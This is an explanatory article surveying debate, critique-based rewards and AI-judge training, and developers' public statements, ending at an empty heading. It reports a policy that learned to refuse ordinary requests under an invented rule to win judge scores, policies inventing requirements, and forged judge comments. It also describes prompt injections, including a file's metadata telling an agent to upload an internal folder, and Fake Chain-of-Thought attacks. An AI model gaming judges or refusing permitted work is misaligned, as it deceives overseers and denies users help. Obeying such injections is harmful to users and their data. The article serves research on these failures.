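Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested debate in 2026 without changing any model weights. Instead of training, it selected the answers that a judge rated highest, which takes less compute and has some of the same effects as training a model to give those answers more often.

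For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the critic used the strongest of, say, ten critiques and the generator chose the solution that scored best against them.

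Here is an illustration with made-up scores for one wrong solution and one correct one.

| Judge's score | Wrong solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Typical critique | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Strongest of ten critiques | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The generator selects the wrong solution without a critique and the correct one with a typical critique. The strongest critique leads to the same choice by a wider margin, so optimising the critic doesn't improve accuracy.

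Arcadia Alignment tested critiques and replies on 28 questions from three sets: programming problems, visual grid puzzles and proofs in the Lean language. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and on the programming problems it reversed the damage from selecting solutions by the judge's score alone. Adding a reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Choosing the strongest critiques or replies made no measurable difference overall.

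Better critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they could work out a specific case in which the program failed. In one problem, a marker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves at random until it has visited both ends. The program's formula gives an average of six steps. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after reading a weak critique that supported that number. When a stronger critique gave the true value as four, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

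Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the true value is five. The marker takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic was right to reject the program, but the critic's calculation was also wrong, and the judge did not notice. In training, both players would have received the reward for a correct verdict even though no one had done the arithmetic correctly.

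In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped considerably, probably because it reduced noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with replies. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by sampling several critiques from a fixed model.

### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

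In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and the questions were about long stories. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final subclaims.

The estimator learned from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. In a sample debate after training, the 3-billion-weight model's estimates were all close to 0.5. The smallest model's estimator was right about 60% of the time and did not improve steadily. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little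 to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou call the failure structural, meaning that incentives that work for ideal players did not produce a strategy these models could learn. Their evidence is too limited to establish this. The prover's probabilities barely changed from the original model's, so the experiment did not show what a trained prover would do. The schedule updated the prover only about 20 times in 100 rounds. Guan and Hou also list the small models, short debates and unreliable checking as limitations. The results do show that the protocol is hard to train and that a developer would first need a model that can split claims sensibly.

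### Does the critic need training?

The main disagreement is over whether the critic must be trained with the generator. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind say this is essential, because debates with frozen critics did no better than RLAIF. Arcadia Alignment found that a frozen critic gave nearly all the benefit. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge or checker | Tasks | Optimisation |
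|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes | Competition mathematics | RL on all weights |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, short reasoning | A weaker language model | Easier mathematics | RL |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no private reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, one word | Programming, puzzles, proofs | Selection from samples |
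| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1–8 billion weights | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Questions about stories | RL with few prover updates |

The most important difference is probably the strength of optimisation. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, and Arcadia Alignment applied it to each question separately. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and spread it to every question, as it did with the fake comments in DeepMind's RLAIF runs. If the generator finds a trick that works against the critic, a critic in training might adapt, but a frozen one can't.

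DeepMind's results support this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, RLVR's performance on new problems suffered much more than RLAIF's reward did. They infer that ways of fooling a judge carry over from one problem to another more easily than mathematical skill does. Arcadia Alignment's method could not reveal such general tricks. Arcadia Alignment says critic training might become useful once the generator starts to exploit a fixed critic.

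The critics' starting ability may matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already a capable critic and had instructions never to concede, whereas DeepMind's policy often conceded at first. But the frozen critics in DeepMind's tests were separate models, and Kenton and colleagues do not say how capable they were.

The judge's one-word answers are a less likely explanation, because optimising the critic still made little difference when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason on the programming problems.

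Another problem is that Arcadia Alignment's method can't detect small gains from a better critic, as Arcadia acknowledges, and debate's entire gain at DeepMind was only about two points. DeepMind's evidence on frozen critics is also weak, because it comes from preliminary runs that the paper describes in one sentence. The claim that critics must learn alongside generators is therefore plausible for long RL runs but not yet well supported.

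A direct test would train the same generator against a frozen weak critic, a frozen strong critic and a critic that keeps learning. Each run would need the same judge and the same number of generator updates, with enough updates for the generator to exploit the frozen critics.

### Beyond mathematics

Developers don't need debate for problems with known answers, because they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Mathematics is still useful in these experiments because researchers can use the answer key to see when the judge has failed. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't help on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on others. DeepMind found that it can help on mathematics, at least for one family of models, but this doesn't mean it will help on other tasks.

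One reason for doubt is that DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it often had an independent way to check the critic. A judge of a research proposal or a long summary may have no comparable check, and may find it harder to tell a persuasive false argument from a sound one. Experiments with models that weren't trained to debate give this concern some support. Carro and colleagues found that debate brought no consistent gain for model judges on scientific and technological claims. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate gave little or no benefit over a single judge when models tried to spot deliberately flawed AI research. But neither project trained the debaters, and the main benefit in DeepMind's study appeared only during training.

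Debate may also work better than results on mathematics problems suggest. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. So even after a critic exposed an error, the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem. If the task were to decide whether a report contains a serious factual error, a critic could settle it by identifying one.

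For open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training with a small judge and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the small judge. But language models can share weaknesses, and the trained model might learn arguments that fool both judges. Human experts could provide a more independent check by assessing a sample of the answers, though this would be slow and they could make mistakes too.

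The DeepMind team also hopes that reducing errors in the reward will prevent wider misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded for tampering with its tests might learn to ignore a user's intentions whenever doing so helps it succeed. Debate could help if the critic exposed the tampering before the judge rewarded it. The mathematics experiment measured only whether final answers were correct, so it does not show whether debate prevents wider misbehaviour.

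## How do model-written critiques become a training signal?

A training algorithm needs an answer to imitate or a number to increase, and developers can get one of these from a written critique in four ways. They can have the model revise its answer and train on the revision, have a judge write a critique before it gives a score, show the critique to a person who is rating the answer, or train the critic together with the model it criticises. Debate uses the last approach, but other critics earn their reward by finding an error that an outside check confirms, or by helping the model improve its answer.

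Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie. The model correctly writes that she was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. It then wrongly adds that she shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband, Pierre. She won that prize alone, and Pierre had died in 1906.

### Training on a revised answer

In the simplest method, the model criticises its biography and then rewrites it. It notes in the critique that Pierre died five years before the 1911 prize, and credits Marie Curie alone in the revision. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the user's original request paired with the revised biography. The critique is left out of the training example, so the model learns to write the better biography on the first attempt.

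Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to make a model less harmful. They began with a model they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with dangerous requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask for a rewrite, the model advises against the idea. They repeated the critique and revision several times, each time drawing at random from a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They then fine-tuned a model on the final revisions.

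The second stage of Constitutional AI trains on preferences instead of revisions. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with human preferences about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The name "Constitutional AI" therefore covers both a critique method and a form of RLAIF, and a developer could use either without the other.

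Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured a model trained to explain its refusals. Bai and colleagues also found that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first.

A model may improve its answer on a second attempt regardless of the critique's content. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* by having Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, revise the same answers with different feedback. Before revision, the answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks on which a model scores the answers.

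| Feedback before the revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| A critique of this answer | 2.78 |

About a third of the full gain came without any critique, so studies that compare revised answers only with first drafts overstate what the critique contributed. The best result came from a specially trained critic. A critic 15 times its size without that training produced a gain of only 1.49.

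### Turning a critique into a score

A judge model can write an assessment of the Curie biography and end it with a score, which then serves as the reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. Training then favoured the answers with higher scores. After three rounds, the model, a Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, had become better at judging and ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by a model.

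The quality of such a reward depends on the judging criteria. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a judging prompt that awards up to five points. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The Curie biography could earn all three points despite its false claim. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, and proposes judging each step of a solution separately.

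Developers often train judges by showing them two answers and rewarding them for picking the one people preferred. With only two options, a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. It might choose a correct biography over a flawed one because of the correct one's layout, and training would then reinforce the critique that praised the layout. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the critique as well as the choice.

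EnGRICH adds two helper models that operate only during training. One lists the points that a good critique of these two answers should make. The other labels each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are wrong, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A misstated point adds twice as much to the score's denominator as a missing one. A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is −1 for a badly formatted response, 0 for the wrong choice, and 1 + λq for the right choice, where q is the critique's score and λ sets how much it counts. A wrong choice gets 0 even with a good critique, because rewarding the critique could encourage the judge to write convincing critiques without choosing well.

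If the judge chooses wrongly in every attempt, it learns nothing from that group of attempts. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

People wrote critiques for only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. The helper that lists the points was trained on those critiques and then produced lists for the other 48,000 pairs too. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests of judging.

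| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Reward for the choice only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Without the reward for critique quality, 26% of the Gemma judge's correct choices rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 17% for the full method. GPT-5.5 assessed the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human ones.

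A better judge is useful for training only if the policy trained with it also improves. Training with the EnGRICH judge for 100 steps raised a small policy's score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions that a program can check, from 84.84 to 87.06. Training with a judge that was trained only on its choices lowered the score to 83.73. The EnGRICH policy also improved on two tests that models score, but the IFEval result is stronger evidence because a policy can't raise that score by persuading a judge.

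### Helping a human rater

A person rating the Curie biography may not know when Pierre died. If a critique mentions the date, the rater knows what to look up. The ratings then train a reward model as in ordinary RLHF, so the critique affects the policy only through the person's judgment.

Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to make a summary misleading.

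OpenAI extended the approach to code with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) say that ordinary answers are hard to train such a critic on because many contain no serious error and raters often can't tell whether an obscure complaint is right. They therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

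The same contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques found it. A reward model was trained on their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In one test, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could pass the check.

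On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The models also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely do better. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

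CriticGPT also invented bugs. A rater who believes an invented bug may give a good answer a low rating, and the reward model then learns to penalise good answers. Longer critiques found more real problems but also contained more false or trivial ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

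A larger bonus favours longer critiques. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, often because they deleted comments. These results don't show how much a chatbot improves when its raters have such critiques to help them.

### Training the critic alongside the generator

In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover writes a solution, and a smaller model called the verifier estimates the probability that it is correct. The prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, and the verifier learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The verifier writes no critique, but like a trained critic, it improves alongside the model it assesses. The aim is to make correct solutions easy for a weaker model or a person to check.

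*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a conflict between accuracy and ease of checking. On grade-school mathematics, the prover reached about 60% accuracy, while a model trained only to be correct reached 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the prover's work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer.

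In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was correct on 57.0% of test problems, the combined system on 56.9%, and their version of the ordinary game on only 22.3%. They suggest that the ordinary game may have scored lower partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They observed that the translator's solutions were shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

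Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (*RLAC*; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does use written criticism. A critic picks out one claim in the generator's answer as likely to be wrong, and an outside validator checks it. If the critic picks the 1911 prize from the Curie biography, the validator compares that claim with Wikipedia and finds it false, so the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the critic picks the birth date, which is correct, the rewards are reversed. The critic gains nothing from the bluffing that DeepMind saw in debate, because persuasive wording does not affect the check.

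An answer is entirely correct only if its weakest claim is correct, so a critic that finds that claim can make checking the others unnecessary. Wu and colleagues used such a critic, in a method called RLAC, to train Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. The RLAC biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts on average (24.3 against 25.1), but also fewer incorrect ones (3.0 against 3.8).

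The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones in a test on a smaller model, accuracy fell slightly below its starting level. RLAC also worked on programming, where the critic proposes test cases that a program might fail. There is no comparable way to check an essay's persuasiveness or a story's pacing.

Another way to reward a critic is to have the generator revise its answer and measure the improvement. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, do this in a system called ECHO. If an answer scores s₀ before the revision and s₁ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

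r = ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)], with η = 0.1.

If correcting the 1911 prize raises the Curie biography's score from 0.90 to 0.95, the critic's reward is ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.288. The same 0.05 improvement from a score of 0.10 would give a reward of only 0.051. A critique that lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.90 would give a reward of −0.288. Rewards are larger for the last corrections to a nearly perfect answer, which are usually harder to find. The η term keeps the reward finite when the score reaches 1.

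Li and colleagues tested ECHO on simulated shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web search. With Qwen3-4B, ECHO averaged 77.9, compared with 70.6 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the plain difference between the scores as the critic's reward lowered the result by 3.3 points on shopping and 4.3 on science. The critic still depends on the source of the scores, and Li and colleagues warn that it may learn to exploit scoring errors.

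Rewarding improvement can also credit the critic for changes it didn't cause. A critique might address only the biography's tone, while the generator fixes the mistake about Pierre unprompted. Kim and colleagues therefore show a judge model the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the generator followed the critique, and that aspect of the answer improved. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and training favours those that score above the average of the four.

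This "actor-conditioned" critic learns to write critiques that a particular generator, or actor, can use. Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote better critiques when judged on their own, but these critiques did little more to improve the same generator's revisions. Training their generator on preference pairs of revised and original answers raised its WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72, compared with 75.41 when the pairs were made with the much larger untrained critic. The main comparison doesn't include a generator trained on revisions written without a critique, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depended on critiques.

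Some of these experiments are relevant to DeepMind's disagreement with Arcadia Alignment about frozen critics. In RLAC's programming runs, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. In its biography runs, a frozen critic led a smaller generator to write fewer facts, which kept the share of correct ones high without making the biographies more informative. With Qwen3-4B, ECHO averaged 69.5 when its critic was frozen, slightly worse than reinforcement learning without a critic.

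These results support DeepMind's view that a critic needs to keep learning, but the frozen critics had apparently never been trained as critics, so some of the difference may come from their lack of skill. Kim and colleagues also trained a critic and then froze it, and the generator trained with it reached 75.96. Continuing to update the critic added only 0.76 points, some of which may have come from collecting new answers as the generator improved.

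### Can a model find faults it could not avoid?

A model can find errors in its own answer even though the same weights produce both the answer and the critique. The difference between a model's ability to assess answers and its ability to write them is called the generation-verification gap. One reason for the gap is that a good answer has to get many things right at once. If a biography contains 20 facts and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole biography has only a 36% chance of being error-free. A critic can check the facts one at a time, and finding even one error is useful. Asking the model when Pierre died may also bring up knowledge it did not use when writing about the prize.

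This doesn't help if the model believes that Pierre was alive in 1911. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives an answer. With a scale factor of 1, a round of training that fully fits this reward squares the odds between two answers. If the odds favoured the correct account of the prize by 60 to 40, they would become about 69 to 31. If they favoured the false account by 60 to 40, the same training would make the error more likely. A written critique can bring in knowledge that this reward can't, but a critic that shares the generator's false belief will still approve the mistake.

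Saunders and colleagues distinguish three abilities: writing an answer, recognising a flawed one, and explaining the flaw. They found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers on most tasks, even though those answers were harder to criticise. However, their measurements suggest that even large models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques, so a favourable critique is weak evidence that a model has found nothing wrong.

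A critic can also help a generator stronger than itself. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.00% of them and Qwen3-8B solved 71.67%. When Qwen3-8B revised its solutions using Qwen3-1.7B's critiques, it solved 75.00%, a gain of two problems. The critic can help without solving the problem itself, for example by suggesting a boundary case to check or pointing out a missing condition.

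The gain was larger on IFEval, where a different pair of models went from 61.61% to 72.11%. These comparisons didn't test the stronger model revising without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself. Bad critiques can also make results worse. On difficult science questions, the stronger model found a correct answer within four attempts 74.75% of the time without critiques. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the figure fell to 68.18%.

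To make the benefit permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the stronger model to give each token the probability it would have given after reading the critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to 68.74%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, but ended at 39.26%. The training kept a critique only if it led to a correct revision, which requires knowing the correct answer. The method therefore doesn't yet solve the problem of supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody can check.

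### When judges reward bad answers

Judges that reason in writing can be harder to exploit than judges that give a score immediately, but a policy can still learn to exploit them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies against the judges. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, and how gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting policies.

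| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no written reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no written reasoning, with a list of criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |

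A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what would happen in training. The judge with a list of criteria had the highest agreement, yet policies still learned to exploit it.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion weights had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave such answers high scores even though its prompt contained instructions against manipulation, and several stronger versions of the prompt also failed to prevent this.

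The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Its answers included made-up requirements and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as part of the user's request.

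Both judges that these policies fooled came from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's models lack. Two policies built on Qwen models and trained in the same way scored lower on the benchmark. The result is still a serious problem for benchmarks that use a model as the judge, because a high score may mean only that the model being tested has learned to influence the judge. It can learn this without training on the benchmark's questions or against its judge.

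Results from the critique methods are more convincing when they include another kind of test. EnGRICH was tested on IFEval, which a program checks. Kim and colleagues asked three students to compare answers without knowing which model had written them, and on 42 of 50 prompts the students preferred those from the generator trained with the critic to those from the original. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept giving higher scores as the answers became useless, which also weakens DeepMind's proposal to check open-ended debate training with such a judge.

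## Which developers have said they use these methods?

OpenAI has made the clearest public statement about a released model. It says it trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic said in 2023 that it trained Claude to criticise and revise its own answers, but its recent system cards describe only the values it trains towards, not the method. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both done research in which they trained models to debate.

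### Grading the statements

Each statement gets one of four grades:

- Grade A: the developer says that it trained a named, released model this way.
- Grade B: the developer's researchers trained some model this way.
- Grade C: the developer describes several agents working together at answer time.
- Grade D: only the press or unnamed sources say that the developer uses the method.

A grade describes what a developer has said, so a statement graded A can still be untrue. The grade also doesn't show how much the method contributed. A company that fine-tuned a model on a thousand self-revised answers could make the same statement as one that used ten million.

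Grade A requires a named model because companies train several versions of each model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Anthropic's statements about the public model's safety training may not hold for that variant.

Most of the evidence comes from system cards and technical reports. A system card mainly covers the safety tests a company ran before release, while a technical report explains how it built the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has more than 200 pages, with less than one on training data and process. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* is a technical report of more than 100 pages, with about 23 on reinforcement learning. OpenAI made its main statement in a research post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), and referred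 back to it in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Research papers such as *Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), supply most of the B grades.

The table covers five developers. It leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, so a developer's absence is not evidence of whether it uses these methods. Words in quotation marks are the developer's own.

| Developer | Model | Method | Grade | What the developer said |
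|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Training on attacks from GPT-Red | A | "We use GPT‑Red to adversarially train GPT‑5.6" |
| OpenAI | Production models since GPT-5.3 | Training with earlier attacking models | A | "used these models in the training of each successive production model" |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Training against an automated attacker | A | "continues to scale our GPT‑Red approach" |
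| OpenAI | GPT-Red, internal only | Self-play between attacker and defenders | B | "trained using self-play reinforcement learning" |
| OpenAI | CriticGPT | Reinforcement learning for a critic | B | A reward model scored its critiques |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Parallel computing at answer time | C at most | "makes use of parallel test time compute" |
| Anthropic | Claude, 2023 | Self-critique, then AI feedback | A | "trained to critique and revise its own responses" |
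| Anthropic | Claude 3 | AI feedback on character | A | Claude ranked its own answers |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Training towards a constitution | None | "aligns with the values described in Claude’s constitution" |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Language models as graders | Just short of A | "may be an LLM grader or not" |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Several agents at answer time | C | Tests of "multi-agent orchestration" |
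| Anthropic | Versions of Claude 2 | Debate | B | A judge model's preference set the reward |
| Google DeepMind | Experimental Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Debate | B | A frozen judge's votes set the reward |
| Microsoft | Research models | Attacker and defender trained together | B | "we explore the efficacy of GRPO in this setting" |
| Microsoft AI | MAI-Thinking-1 | Specialist models and self-distillation | None | "without distillation from third-party models" |
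| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | AI feedback for general chat | A | Another language model scored the answers |

### OpenAI's attacking model

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent for interviews about a database feature. The search returns a file whose metadata contains an apparent diagnostic command to upload an internal folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 followed the command, while GPT-5.6 identified it as an injected instruction and ignored it.

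OpenAI trained GPT-Red in simulated settings. Each setting specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a local file or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure. It trained against a varied set of language models that were learning at the same time, and these were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. Requiring them to complete the task stops them from winning by refusing everything.

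OpenAI calls this self-play but doesn't say in the post whether the defenders started from the same weights as GPT-Red. If they were unrelated models, GPT-Red trained against separate learners rather than copies of itself.

OpenAI writes that it used GPT-Red to generate injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished its own training, so GPT-5.6 may not have taken part in that contest. The A in the table is therefore for training on attacks from a model that learned by self-play. OpenAI does not say in the post that it trained GPT-5.6 itself by self-play.

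Keeping the two models separate also avoids the drawback of Self-RedTeam's shared weights. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and releases only the model trained to resist it.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. In a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

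Those results show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but they don't show how much it improved GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. The two models presumably differ in many other ways, and OpenAI's post doesn't compare Sol with a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on Sol, but this test favours Sol because its training included attacks written by GPT-Red.

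An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. As the name suggests, they pass off an attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. They could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy in DeepMind's RLAIF experiment similarly learned to forge comments from its judge.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence, because OpenAI included attackers that were not used in training. Such attackers produced the multi-turn attacks and half the prompts in the fixed set of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra was more robust than earlier models on both tests. On indirect prompt injections, where the malicious text comes from a third party, OpenAI's measure of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which is about 18 times fewer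 failures, but that evaluation again used GPT-Red.

OpenAI says it did not use the held-out attacker to generate training data, which implies that it did use others. OpenAI therefore probably trained Astra on model-written jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, but this is an inference from its description of a test.

### What silence in a system card is worth

OpenAI's own documents show why the absence of a method from a company's documents is poor evidence that the company doesn't use it. The training section of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has one paragraph on data and another on reinforcement learning, and neither mentions a trained attacker. The section on prompt injection doesn't mention one either, though OpenAI says there that the test attacks came from the same data as those used in training.

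In July, OpenAI said it had used progressively stronger red-teaming models to train every production model since GPT-5.3, including GPT-5.4. Anyone who had concluded from the March card that OpenAI wasn't using the method would have been wrong, and could not have found out until July.

The training sections have changed little from model to model. OpenAI used nearly the same text for GPT-5 and repeated it for GPT-5.6, even though the post about GPT-Red describes GPT-5.6's adversarial training in detail. Astra's paragraph on reinforcement learning is identical to GPT-5.4's, while the paragraph on data shrank from 97 words to 23. OpenAI's separate summary of training content for the European Union gives broad size bands for Astra's data, such as more than a million hours each of audio and video, but these don't show who or what assigned the rewards.

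In the repeated paragraph, OpenAI writes that its models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This describes a skill that fits almost any source of reward, so it does not show that the models were trained with model-generated critique. A model can learn to check its own work when a program rewards only its final answers. For the counting question in the first section, a solution in which the model notices the double subtraction and changes 31 to 40 would earn a reward, and training would make such checks more common without another model having to criticise anything.

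In Astra's card, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI does not say whether the graders were people, programs, language models or a mixture.

### Anthropic's change of emphasis

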